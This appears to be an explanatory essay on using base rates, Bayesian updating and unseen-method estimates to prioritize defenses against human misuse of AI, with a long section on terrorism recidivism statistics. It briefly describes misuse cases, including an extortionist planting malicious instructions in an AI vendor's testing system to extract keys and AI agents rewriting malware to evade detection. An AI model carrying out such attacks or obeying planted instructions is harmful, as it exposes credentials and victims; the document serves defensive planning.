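# Using Base Rates of Prior Attempts to Prioritize Defenses Against AI Misuse

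## The choice between known patterns and new threats

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a person or group to do harm. Companies that run general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT), look for misuse among their own users and try to stop it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts these cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

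No company can guard against every kind of misuse equally well. It has a limited number of investigators, and there are limits on how much computing it will use to check traffic and how many innocent customers it will turn away. It therefore has to decide which misuse to work on first. One approach is to look at what people have already tried and expect more of it. Another is novelty-focused threat modeling, which ranks dangers by what a new model would make possible, whether or not anyone has tried it.

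### The tools and what they cost

Misuse classifiers automatically flag or block harmful requests to a model and harmful answers from it. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a lightweight probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1% to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the design, cites a 23% overhead for an earlier system, which refused 0.38% of requests in production. Computation is now less of a constraint, but someone still has to choose what the classifier should look for, and each added category can cause more false alarms.

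An account ban cuts off a user whom the company has caught. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, a figure that covers every kind of policy breach, including use from unsupported countries. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period and won 42,000 of them, or about 11%. In the previous six months, Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. These figures show that bans wrongly cut off some users, but they don't give the rate of wrongful bans, since some of those users presumably never appeal.

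Investigations are carried out by people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a process in which staff spot suspicious activity, work out what the actor was doing, identify the actor where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to improve the classifiers. An investigation can uncover far more than the signal that prompted it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a sham think tank whose website was full of copied and misattributed academic work.

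Other tools control who gets access. One is the identity check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that some users must show a government photo ID, and may also have to take a live selfie, before they can use certain capabilities. Trusted access programs go further and give sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI runs one for computer security work, on the premise that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must go through a government ID check and protect their accounts with a physical security key.

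Finally, a company can test a model before release by measuring its dangerous abilities and trying jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (2025), the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). No outsider has used the model at this stage, so there is no record of its misuse, and testers have to reason from its capabilities or from the misuse of earlier models.

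### Base rates, reference classes and attempts

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined group over a defined period, before considering the details of a particular case. The reference class is the group of past cases an analyst uses to calculate the rate. The analyst chooses both the group and the period, and these choices can change the rate substantially.

The base rate of terrorism depends heavily on the period used to calculate it. According to an opinion article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, foreign-born terrorists murdered 3,046 people on US soil from 1975 to 2023, and the yearly chance of dying in such an attack was about one in 4.5 million. If the count starts in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the chance falls to about one in 157 million, which is about 35 times lower.

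The choice of group matters as much. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022) collects yearly attack rates for a range of political and religious groups. Irish republicans carried out an average of 24.7 attacks a year in the 2010s. That is 57 attacks per million among the 434,000 people in Northern Ireland who called themselves nationalists. The post also lists a smaller group, the 94,300 people who told a 2007 survey that they had a lot of sympathy with republican violence. If all the attackers came from that group, the rate is about 260 per million. Neither figure is wrong, but a defender who can't tell sympathizers from other nationalists can use only the lower one.

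An attempt is an effort to cause harm, whether it succeeded, failed or was stopped. Counting attempts gives an analyst more data than counting successes. Of the 112 foreign-born terrorists in the Cato article who were convicted of attacking or planning attacks in the United States, nine had murdered someone and 12 more had injured someone. Counting attempts also requires more judgment. The same article does not treat as serious a plot to assassinate former President George W. Bush in which everyone involved from the beginning, except the man who went to prison, worked for the FBI. Attempts to misuse AI systems are even harder to identify, because a request that a model refuses may come from a criminal, a security researcher or a bored teenager.

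### Same actor, same target, same method

"They will try it again" can mean that the same actor will return, that someone will attack the same target again, or that someone will reuse a known method. All three apply when one gang sends the same bank the same fraudulent email every month. Often, however, only one or two apply, and the right tool depends on which ones a defender faces.

New actors can adopt known methods. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a spying campaign, exposed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the Chinese state-sponsored group GTG-1002 had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work without human help. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of actor it investigated, including lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. Banning the original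 group does not stop these imitators, but a classifier that recognizes the method might.

Known actors can also adopt new methods. Public reporting links an actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group. GTG-20006's operators set up AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, to keep rewriting it until the products no longer did. Signatures of earlier malware are of little use against code that keeps changing. Knowledge of the actor still helps because its interests were steady. It most often targeted Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic staff.

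Targets can stay the same while actors and methods change. For example, a thief who steals login credentials for AI services can sell them, run attacks at the owner's expense, or hide behind the owner's name. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that stole credentials through a fake discount reseller, a French-speaking hacktivist who scanned public software containers for exposed keys, and an extortionist, GTG-50020, who planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's testing system to extract its keys. GTG-50020 had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, so in that case the actor and much of the technique were old, but the target was new. Because the thieves vary so much, the most dependable defense may be to protect the keys themselves and warn the customers who hold them.

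### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The chance that a past offender attacks again, P(attack | past offender), is a different quantity from the share of attacks that past offenders commit, P(past offender | attack), where the bar means "given". One can be small while the other is large, and calculating one from the other requires the sizes of the groups.

Suppose that 10 million people use an AI service and the company has caught 1,000 of them attempting serious harm. Over the next year, 3% of those 1,000 try again, under new accounts if necessary, and one in 100,000 of the other users makes a first attempt. Each person tries at most once that year. These figures are hypothetical; real rates of reoffending depend heavily on the offense and on what counts as a repeat.

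| | Known offenders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Chance of an attempt in the year | 3% | 0.001% |
| Attempts | 30 | about 100 |
| Share of all attempts | 23% | 77% |

Relative risk is the chance of an event in one group divided by the chance in another. Here, known offenders have a 3% chance of making an attempt in a year and other users have a 0.001% chance, so the relative risk is 3,000. Still, 97% of known offenders do nothing further that year, and more than three-quarters of attempts come from people the company has never caught.

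Any one of these figures can mislead when read alone. Known offenders are worth watching even though their rate is only 3%, because the company would find one attempt for every 33 of them it watched, against one for every 100,000 or so other users. But despite the relative risk of 3,000, perfectly blocking everyone on a list of known offenders would still leave about 100 of the 130 attempts unprevented.

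The known offenders' share of attempts also depends on the size of the service. Suppose the service grows to 100 million users while the list stays at 1,000 names and each person's risk stays the same. Newcomers would then make about 1,000 attempts, and the known offenders' share would drop from 23% to about 3%, even though their relative risk would still be 3,000.

### The case for the record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has mainly sped up or scaled existing methods of cyberattack rather than created new ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. If this pattern holds, a company that prepares for familiar methods used faster and at greater scale will be prepared for most attacks.

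Jackson and colleagues think companies have focused too much on new threats. They compared the thresholds at which AI developers say a model's hacking ability calls for stronger safeguards, and found that five developers' thresholds involved zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. One of Meta's thresholds concerned the fully automated takeover of a corporate network with every patch installed. In January 2026 they called such events low-probability and high-impact. They worried that companies fixed on these events would neglect common techniques and the gradual ways in which AI might change them.

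Warning analysts face little penalty for a false alarm and a large one for a missed attack, so an unchecked list of imagined threats tends to grow. The Cato Institute article makes this argument about terrorism, and notes that the political scientist Graham Allison predicted nuclear terrorist attacks in the 1990s and again before 2010. The article is advocacy, written to rebut Allison and a co-author, but the same incentives plausibly exist well beyond terrorism. Base rates provide at least some check on such warnings.

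### The case for new threats

The judgment that such attacks were improbable soon became outdated. In September 2026, eight months after Jackson and colleagues published, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Counts of earlier attacks could not have measured what people would do with such a model, because no such model had been available.

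Records also lag behind in more ordinary ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds its baseline from historical attack rates, but notes that most of the underlying statistics predate attackers' widespread adoption of AI. Defenses change the record too, because attackers typically devise new methods once a defense works against the old ones, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* points out. A rising count of attacks may partly reflect better detection.

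Past attacks can also be a poor guide to severity. About 98% of the deaths in the Cato count came from the September 11 attacks, which were 213 times as deadly as the next-worst attack by foreign-born terrorists. In the summer of 2001, an analyst using that series would have had a fair idea of how often foreign-born terrorists attacked but almost no idea how many people they could kill. Those who think a few events might cause most of the harm from AI misuse have reason to spend heavily on defenses against events that have never happened.

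Much of the disagreement depends on rosehadshar's distinction between how many actors are willing to cause great harm and how many are capable of it. Past attempts are fairly good evidence of willingness, which may change slowly, but new AI models mostly change capability. Planning therefore depends on uplift, the extra harm an actor can do with an AI system compared with the tools otherwise available, and on who gets it. If uplift goes mainly to people who were already trying, the old list of actors remains largely useful even as their methods change. But if it makes large numbers of willing but incompetent people into competent attackers, few of them will be on any list.

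Some risk modelers combine evidence about known patterns and new threats in one calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* starts from the historical rate and then estimates how much AI adds to it, though that estimate has the least historical evidence behind it. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), proposes using the results to decide where scarce defensive resources should go.

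## How past attempts become a forecast

To turn a record into a forecast, an analyst chooses a reference class, counts the attempts in it, and divides by the exposure, the amount of opportunity the record covers, such as the number of accounts, users or years. The analyst then estimates how uncertain the rate is and revises it as new cases arrive.

Suppose a company wants to know how often customers will try to get its model to write ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its reference class is paying customers, and its investigators confirmed 12 attempts in six months. The company had 4 million paid accounts throughout that period, or 2 million account-years of exposure, so the rate was six attempts per million account-years. With 5 million paid accounts next year, it should expect about 30 attempts.

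This calculation depends on what counts as one attempt. A person who sends 40 requests in an afternoon could add 40 to the count or one, so the company has to pick a rule and keep to it. The calculation also depends on how exposure is measured. Dividing by accounts makes sense if attempts grow with the number of customers. If the same few gangs make all the attempts no matter how many other people sign up, dividing by time is better, and the forecast for next year is 24.

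Twelve is also a small number. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Under this model, 12 observed attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true average of about 6 to 21 per half-year, or an expected 16 to 52 or so for next year's 5 million accounts. Real attacks often come in bursts, which makes the true uncertainty larger. Self-exciting models, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, are meant to account for this.

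### Updating a rate

Bayesian updating starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to give a posterior. The gamma distribution, written Gamma(s, r), is a convenient prior for rates and has a mean of s/r. This prior influences the posterior about as much as a record of s events in r units of exposure would. If the analyst then observes y events in n further units, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the posterior is Gamma(s + y, r + n).

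Bayes Rules' *Conjugate Families*, a textbook chapter, estimates how many fraudulent phone calls one person receives per day by combining a prior guess with observed counts. The guess was about five calls per day, and probably between two and seven, which fits a Gamma(10, 2) prior with a mean of 10/2 = 5. Over four days, 6, 2, 2 and 1 calls came in, a total of 11 and an average of 2.75. The posterior is Gamma(10 + 11, 2 + 4) = Gamma(21, 6), with a mean of 21/6 = 3.5 calls per day. The standard deviation falls from 1.58 to 0.76, and there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between about 2.2 and 5.1.

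The posterior mean of 3.5 is a weighted average in which the prior guess of 5 counts for two days and the observed 2.75 counts for four. The prior keeps a small sample from producing an extreme forecast. If the data had been a single day without fraudulent calls, the raw rate would have forecast that there would never be another, while the posterior mean would have been 10/3, or about 3.3. After 100 days at an average of 2.75, the prior would hardly matter, and the posterior mean would be 2.79.

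A strong prior can also keep an estimate from moving as much as it should. Gamma(1000, 200) has the same mean of 5 but counts as much as 200 days of data, so the same four days of calls would move the estimate only to 4.96. An analyst who uses a strong prior should say where it came from and show the estimate a weaker one would produce.

A forecast is less certain than the estimated rate might suggest. At 3.5 calls per day, the expected total for the next 30 days is 105 calls. If the true rate were exactly 3.5, the standard deviation of that total would be about 10 calls. Including the uncertainty in the rate raises the standard deviation to about 25. Someone deciding how many investigators to hire needs the larger figure.

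The gamma-Poisson update handles one rate at a time. Jackson and colleagues propose modeling AI-enabled cyberattacks with Bayesian networks, which link several uncertain quantities so that evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. Their example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Updating such a network follows the same logic as the gamma-Poisson update but requires justifying many more priors.

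### Updating the chance of a return

The chance that a known actor tries again lies between 0 and 1, so it needs a different prior. The beta distribution, Beta(α, β), has a mean of α/(α + β) and carries the weight of α + β past cases. If y out of n actors try again, the beta-binomial update gives a posterior of Beta(α + y, β + n − y), as Bayes Rules also sets out.

Suppose a company expects 5% of the actors it bans to return within a year and gives that expectation the weight of 40 cases, so its prior is Beta(2, 38). It then follows 60 banned actors for a year, and six return. The posterior is Beta(2 + 6, 38 + 54), or Beta(8, 92). Its mean is 8%, between the prior's 5% and the observed 10%, and its 95% range runs from about 3.5% to 14%.

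The prior matters more when the company looks at a small subgroup. Say only three of its banned actors ran romance scams, and two of them returned. With the same Beta(2, 38) prior, the estimated return rate is 4/43, or about 9%, whereas the raw rate of 67% might lead a manager to conclude that romance scammers are exceptionally persistent. If none of the three had returned, the estimate would be 2/43, or about 5%, instead of zero.

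This calculation treats each actor's return as independent. If the 60 actors all worked for one gang, they might return together or not at all, and the company would have learned much less than it would from 60 independent actors.

### When nothing has happened yet

A record with no events still puts an upper bound on the risk. If each of n independent cases has the same probability p of producing an event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, is good when n is larger than about 30. For ten event-free years, it gives 30% per year, while the exact bound is 26%.

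If a company gives 3,000 vetted biologists a version of its model with fewer restrictions and finds no attempted misuse in a year, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one attempt per 1,000 users per year. This rules out widespread misuse among these biologists, but it does not make the risk negligible. With 2 million similar users, the same bound would allow up to 2,000 attempts per year, and it may not apply to the general public, who have not been vetted. Lowering the bound to one attempt per million users per year would take 3 million user-years without an attempt. These figures assume that the company detects every attempt. If it catches only half, the bound doubles.

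The best estimate may lie far below the rule's ceiling, and how far depends almost entirely on the prior. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance of another success after s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is equivalent to starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior. For the biologists, this gives 1/3,002. A prior with an average of 1% and the weight of a single case, Beta(0.01, 0.99), gives about one in 300,000. These estimates differ by a factor of 100, yet both are consistent with a record of no successes. A prior of exactly zero is worse than either, because no evidence can raise it.

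### Estimating the chance of a new method

Even a long record of attempts may not contain the method an attacker uses next. If an analyst gives each method a probability equal to its share of past attempts, the probabilities add up to 100% and leave nothing for methods that nobody has tried. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of colored balls, where the task is to estimate, after drawing n balls, how likely the next one is to have a new color.

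Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this question at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). In the Good-Turing estimate, the probability that the next observation is of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Biologists now use their approach to estimate how many undiscovered genetic variants will turn up as they sequence more genomes.

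The following invented log has 1,000 attempts at misuse, which investigators have sorted into 85 methods.

| Times a method appears in the log | Methods | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 40 | 40 |
| Twice | 15 | 30 |
| 3–20 times | 20 | 180 |
| More than 20 times | 10 | 750 |
| Total | 85 | 1,000 |

Forty methods appear exactly once in the log of 1,000 attempts, so the chance that the next attempt uses an unseen method is about 40/1,000, or 4%. To see why, we can remove a random attempt from the log and treat it as the next to arrive. Its method will look new only if it appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 attempts.

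The same approach corrects the estimates for rare methods. Good and Turing's formula for the combined probability of all methods seen k times is (k + 1) times the number of methods seen k + 1 times, divided by the number of attempts. The log has 40 methods seen once and 15 seen twice, so the estimated combined probability of the 40 is 2 × 15/1,000, or 3%, although they make up 4% of the log. Each therefore has a probability of about 0.075%, a quarter less than its 0.1% share of the log.

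A defender can also estimate how many new methods will appear in further attempts by using Good-Toulmin estimation, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes. Let t be the number of further attempts divided by the number already in the log. The estimate is t times the number of methods seen once, minus t² times the number seen twice, plus t³ times the number seen three times, and so on. For the next 100 attempts, t is 0.1 and the first two terms are 4 − 0.15, so the defender should expect just under four new methods. Forecasts beyond another 1,000 attempts become erratic, because t is then greater than 1 and its higher powers grow.

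*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the estimator behind the 4% figure at between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 1,000 attempts, the typical error is about 2.5 percentage points at worst. That is accurate enough to tell 4% from 20%, but not 0.1% from 0.01%, which no general method can do. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the underlying distribution, no estimator is guaranteed a small error relative to the true value, however long the record.

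The 4% is also a total for all unseen methods. It could belong to one method missing from the log by chance or be spread over hundreds of obscure ones, and it doesn't indicate which would do the most damage. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that most results in this field apply only to the total, while some decisions require a bound on each unseen outcome.

The estimate depends heavily on how investigators classify methods. The Russian espionage group that had AI agents keep rewriting its malware could account for one method or for dozens. If investigators count every rewritten file as a new method, nearly everything in the log appears once and the estimate approaches 100%. If they group all malware together, the estimate may fall close to zero. The useful level of detail depends on the defense, so a new version counts as a new method if it would get past the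 existing classifier.

The most important assumption behind the estimate is that the logged attempts and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution. New models and new safeguards can change that distribution. An analyst can look for such changes by computing the estimate from the earlier part of the log and comparing it with what followed. If 36 methods appear exactly once in the first 800 attempts, the estimate at that point is 4.5%, which implies about nine new methods in the last 200. If those 200 contain 25 new methods instead, the distribution was probably changing, and the 4% estimate for the next attempt is likely to be too low. Passing this test is only weak reassurance, because the distribution could still change after the log ends.

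### Which past cases count

The attack rate for Irish republicans was several times higher with a narrower reference class. rosehadshar's figures for loyalists, who use violence to keep Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom, vary even more. Loyalists carried out an average of 4.6 attacks per year in the 2010s. The table divides that average by the size of each of three groups, on the assumption that all the attackers belonged to that group.

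| Reference class | People | Attacks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| People who call themselves unionists | 578,000 | 8 |
| People with a lot of sympathy for loyalist violence | 56,600 | 81 |
| Members of loyalist paramilitary groups | 12,500 | 368 |

The estimated risk from a single paramilitary member is 46 times the risk from a single unionist, although both estimates use the same number of attacks. The estimate for the narrowest class is the least certain, even though that class seems the most informative. The 12,500 membership figure comes from a news report, and the post notes another estimate of several hundred. With 500 members, the rate would be 9,200 per million, or nearly 1% per year.

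The choice also affects forecasts for a new population. Suppose 10 million people gain access to a dangerous technology and carry out terrorist attacks at the same rate as some existing group. Rosehadshar's worldwide rate of 1.45 attacks per million people gives a forecast of 14 or 15 attacks per year, while the Western rate of 0.3 gives three. The post suggests the Western rate for anyone who thinks access will be concentrated in richer, more stable countries. Forecasters have to judge that separately, because the attack data don't show who will get the technology.

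### Is any reference class the right one?

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Under this rule, a forecaster would use data on paramilitary members rather than on unionists in general, as long as there were enough data on the members. The rule only works when one class contains the other, so it can't be used to choose between two classes that partly overlap.

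Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell a standard example in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. At a rodeo, 99% of the people who attended had not paid. Among the former Boy Scouts there, only 10% had not paid, and among the Canadians, 33%. The natural class for estimating whether Alfred paid would be Canadian former Boy Scouts, but he is the only one there, so there is no record for that class. An AI company faces the same difficulty when a new account from a well-regarded university connects through a network popular with criminals. The company may have good data about the university and the network but none about the combination.

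Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the problem, because any account of probability informative enough to guide decisions runs into some version of it. He sees probability as fundamentally conditional, so we can ask for the probability of an outcome for Alfred given that he is a Scout, or given that he is Canadian, but not for its probability without any condition. This explains what the number means, but a defender still has to decide which condition to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly locates the difficulty in deciding which objective facts should constrain a person's beliefs about a single case.

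Roth and Tolbert show that data can settle much of the disagreement between models that make many predictions, though they accept that it cannot settle a single case. If two models score every account for risk, the accounts on which the first model's score is substantially higher than the second's form a reference class. If the first model predicts an average risk of 30% for that class and the second predicts 10%, the actual share of bad accounts must be at least 10 percentage points away from one of those predictions. The analyst corrects the worse model and repeats the process, also using the accounts on which the second model's score is higher. Each correction reduces the corrected model's overall error, so the process must end, and by then the models rarely disagree by much.

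In their example, the two models end up within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, using no more than about 34,000 data points. That is practical for hospital readmissions, their illustration, but less useful for rare misuse. In the hypothetical AI service described earlier, known offenders had a 3% chance of making an attempt and other users had a 0.001% chance. Those predictions differ by less than five points, so they would count as agreeing. Tightening the tolerance to half a point would multiply the data requirement by about 3,000 if the models began with the same error. The analyst would also have to learn how each case turned out, and the cases would have to come from a stable population.

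For rare threats, a practical compromise is to take the prior from a broad class and update it with data from a narrower one. A company with little data on romance scammers can start from the return rate of everyone it has banned, as the Beta(2, 38) example did, and let the narrower record count for more as it grows. It still has to decide which broad class to use and how many cases the prior should count as. When reasonable choices lead to different decisions, the company should show the competing forecasts side by side, because averaging them would hide the assumption the decision depends on.

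## Whether convicted terrorists offend again

Few people who serve a sentence for terrorism return to terrorism. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) reports that studies usually find that between 1% and 5% do, though a few find rates of about 60%. Most of the gap comes from differences in whom the researchers followed, for how long, and what they counted as a return.

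Recidivism is a new offense by someone already convicted or sanctioned. Some researchers count only new terrorism convictions, while others count any crime. Re-engagement is a return to terrorist activity with or without a new conviction, so its rate is higher than the rate of second terrorism convictions.

### Low rates after a conviction

Vande Velde and Mine followed 407 people through Belgium's central criminal record. An earlier study used court judgments on 557 jihadists in Belgium. *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (Hodwitz, 2021) tracked people convicted of terrorism-related crimes in the United States after September 11, 2001. *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (Silke and Morrison, 2020) collects results from other countries, including government figures for England and Wales and a study of people supervised by a specialist team in the Dutch probation service.

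| Place | People followed | Period | What counted as a return | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, court judgments | 557 jihadist convicts | 1990–2019 | Second terrorism conviction after a clear break, usually prison | 13 (2.3%) |
| Belgium, criminal record | 407 terrorism convicts | 2006–2024 | New terrorism conviction | 10 (2.5%) |
| United States | 354 released convicts | 2001–2020 | Any new crime | 11 (3.1%) |
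| England and Wales | 196 released prisoners | 2013–2019 | New terrorism conviction | 6 (3.1%) |
| Netherlands | 189 probation clients | 2012–2018 | New terrorism-related offense | 8 (4.2%) |

The counts are too small to rank the countries. At the 95% confidence level, six returns among 196 people are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6.5%, and eight among 189 with a rate of about 2% to 8%.

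The new offenses were also mostly less serious than the headlines suggested. The study of Belgian judgments found ten more people who had gone back to terrorism without a second conviction, and four disputed cases, for a total of 27, or 4.8%. None of the 27 was plotting an attack the second time. Most had gone abroad to fight or tried to. In the United States, the 11 new crimes included minor theft, forgery, drug offenses, food-stamp fraud and driving without a license. The only one with even a loose connection to terrorism involved a man who had smuggled people for profit, including members of Hezbollah, and went back to smuggling. At most, one in 354 returned to anything related to terrorism.

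Hodwitz contrasts these results with the 30–60% of ordinary offenders who return to crime within three to five years. The comparison is fair only if both sides count the same offenses, and Belgium's 2.5% leaves out crimes such as shoplifting, which ordinary recidivism statistics include. When Vande Velde and Mine included every offense, the Belgian rate rose to 18.7%, or 76 people. For about half of them, the first new offense was a traffic offense, and without those people the rate would be about 9%.

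That is still almost three times the American rate for any new crime. Some of the difference may be real, but some probably comes from differences in the records used. Hodwitz relied on court records, media reports and existing datasets, which can miss petty crime more easily than a national criminal register can. For example, one grocery theft entered the American data years late, after a municipality began putting its records online.

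### Where the high rates come from

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes counts of former Guantanamo Bay detainees who have returned to terrorist or insurgent activity. According to ODNI's *Summary of the Reengagement of Detainees Formerly Held at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba* (2025), the United States had transferred 739 detainees by October 1, 2024. The agencies had confirmed that 137 of them (18.5%) had returned to such activity and suspected that another 97 (13.1%) had.

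These categories require much less proof than a conviction. To confirm a case, the agencies need a preponderance of information that the person is directly involved in terrorist activity. A single plausible but unverified report is enough to list a case as suspected. Most of the detainees had never been convicted of anything, so for some the "return" may have been their first involvement. Silke and Morrison cite a 2014 independent review that applied stricter criteria and found that at most 8.4% of former detainees had re-engaged, counting both confirmed and suspected cases. The equivalent official figure in January 2017 was 29%.

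Counting only convictions causes the opposite error. Usman Khan left prison in England in December 2018 after serving eight years for planning terrorist attacks. In November 2019 he killed two people in London, and the police shot him dead. Because he was never convicted of the killings, the government's figures do not count him among the six recidivists. Including him raises the rate only slightly, from 3.1% to 3.6%, but greatly increases the harm counted. The Belgian judgments likewise leave out Oussama Atar, the reported mastermind of the attacks on Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. American forces had detained him in Iraq years earlier, but no Belgian court had convicted him.

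Some samples overrepresent people who were likely to return. *Returning to the Fight* (Altier, Boyle and Horgan, 2020) studied 185 periods of involvement in terrorism described in 87 autobiographies. Of the 85 people whose histories could be assessed, 52 (61%) had re-engaged. Someone who spent decades in a terrorist movement is more likely to write a memoir than someone who left after a year, as the paper acknowledges. The sample is therefore more useful for comparing the people in it than for estimating how often terrorists return. Those who kept radical beliefs and contacts with other terrorists were more likely to return, and older people were less likely to. Marriage, children and jobs did not generally protect against a return, at least in the short term.

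The Center for the Analysis of Terrorism in Paris also found that 60% of people who left France to fight in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Iraq between 1986 and 2011 committed a new terrorist offense after coming back. They had all gone to war, unlike someone convicted of sending money to a banned group, and at least nine years had passed since the last of them left. Other researchers looked at jihadist fighters worldwide and counted only those who joined an attack or plot after returning home. They put the share well below 10%, and possibly below 1%.

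Researchers in Israel followed 1,557 residents of Jerusalem whom the prison service classed as security prisoners. Within five years of release, 60.2% were back in prison for another security offense, while 41.3% of ordinary Israeli prisoners were back for an ordinary crime. This result is the hardest to explain away because the sample was large, the records were official, and re-imprisonment is a firmer measure than suspicion.

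Silke and Morrison doubt that these prisoners resemble convicted terrorists in the West. They had served an average of only 32 weeks, some less than a week, and some had not been convicted when they were released. Many may have been rioters or street protesters. An earlier Israeli study by Walk and Berman supports this doubt, finding that 7.9% of the security prisoners released in 2008 returned to prison for a security offense within five years and 25.9% for an ordinary crime. Even within one country, the choice of sample and offense category can apparently change the rate severalfold. Still, the Jerusalem figures are a reason not to assume that the 1–5% rate holds for terrorists everywhere.

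### What survival analysis adds

A raw percentage gives the same weight to someone released last month and someone released ten years ago, although the first has had little time to reoffend. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, corrects for this. It divides the follow-up period into short intervals and calculates the share of people still under observation who reoffended in each one. Multiplying the shares who did not reoffend gives the chance of not reoffending during the whole period.

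Suppose that researchers follow 100 former prisoners, and ten reoffend in the first year. Forty of the other 90 were released only a year ago, so their records stop there. Five of the remaining 50 reoffend in the second year. The raw rate of reoffending is 15%. But 90% avoided a new offense in the first year, and 90% of those still observed avoided one in the second, so the estimated chance of avoiding one for two years is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The estimated two-year rate of reoffending is therefore 19%.

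The 40 people whose records stopped early are called censored. They count toward the first year's estimate but not later ones, so they aren't treated as people who never reoffended. This method works only if people whose records stop early would have reoffended at the same rate as those who remain. For that reason, Vande Velde and Mine excluded 208 people convicted in their absence, many of whom may have died or emigrated. Only 2.4% of the excluded group had a recorded new conviction, and including them would have lowered the overall rate from 18.7% to about 13%.

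With this method, Vande Velde and Mine estimate that slightly more than 20% of people convicted of terrorism in Belgium commit a new offense within five years, and that the share levels off after that. The estimate covers all crimes because ten new terrorism convictions are too few to model separately.

This study counts time from conviction because the criminal record does not show when people left prison. Someone who spends five years in prison therefore appears to have gone five years without reoffending. This probably explains why leaders of terrorist groups, who had received much longer sentences, had about a quarter of the risk of people who had only provided material assistance.

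Court delays also make recent reoffending hard to measure. On average, 1.6 years passed between a new offense and the conviction for it. None of the 80 people first convicted in 2022 or later had a recorded new offense, which more likely reflects this delay than a sudden improvement in behavior. Survival analysis does not correct for the delay, because it counts these people as observed and not reoffending until the day the data end.

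The number of known repeat offenders rises with longer follow-up in nearly every dataset. Vande Velde and Mine had data on 286 people from an earlier round of the same research, and four more years of records raised the number with a new offense from 43 to 73. In the United States, Hodwitz found four recidivists among 247 released convicts in 2018 and 11 among 354 two years later, though several of the added cases involved old offenses that had only just come to light.

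Guantanamo provides an unusually long record of one fixed group, the 532 detainees transferred before January 22, 2009. ODNI (2012) had confirmed the re-engagement of 92 of them (17.3%) by the end of 2011. By October 2024 the number was 122 (22.9%), so a count that stopped in 2011 would have missed about a quarter of the confirmed cases.

Many of those who reoffend do so quickly. In the study of Belgian judgments, the median gap between release and renewed terrorist activity was nine months among the 17 people with known dates. Four of the 11 recidivists in Hodwitz's study reoffended within about a year, although two others took 15 and 16 years. Supervision is probably most valuable soon after release, but no fixed period would cover every case.

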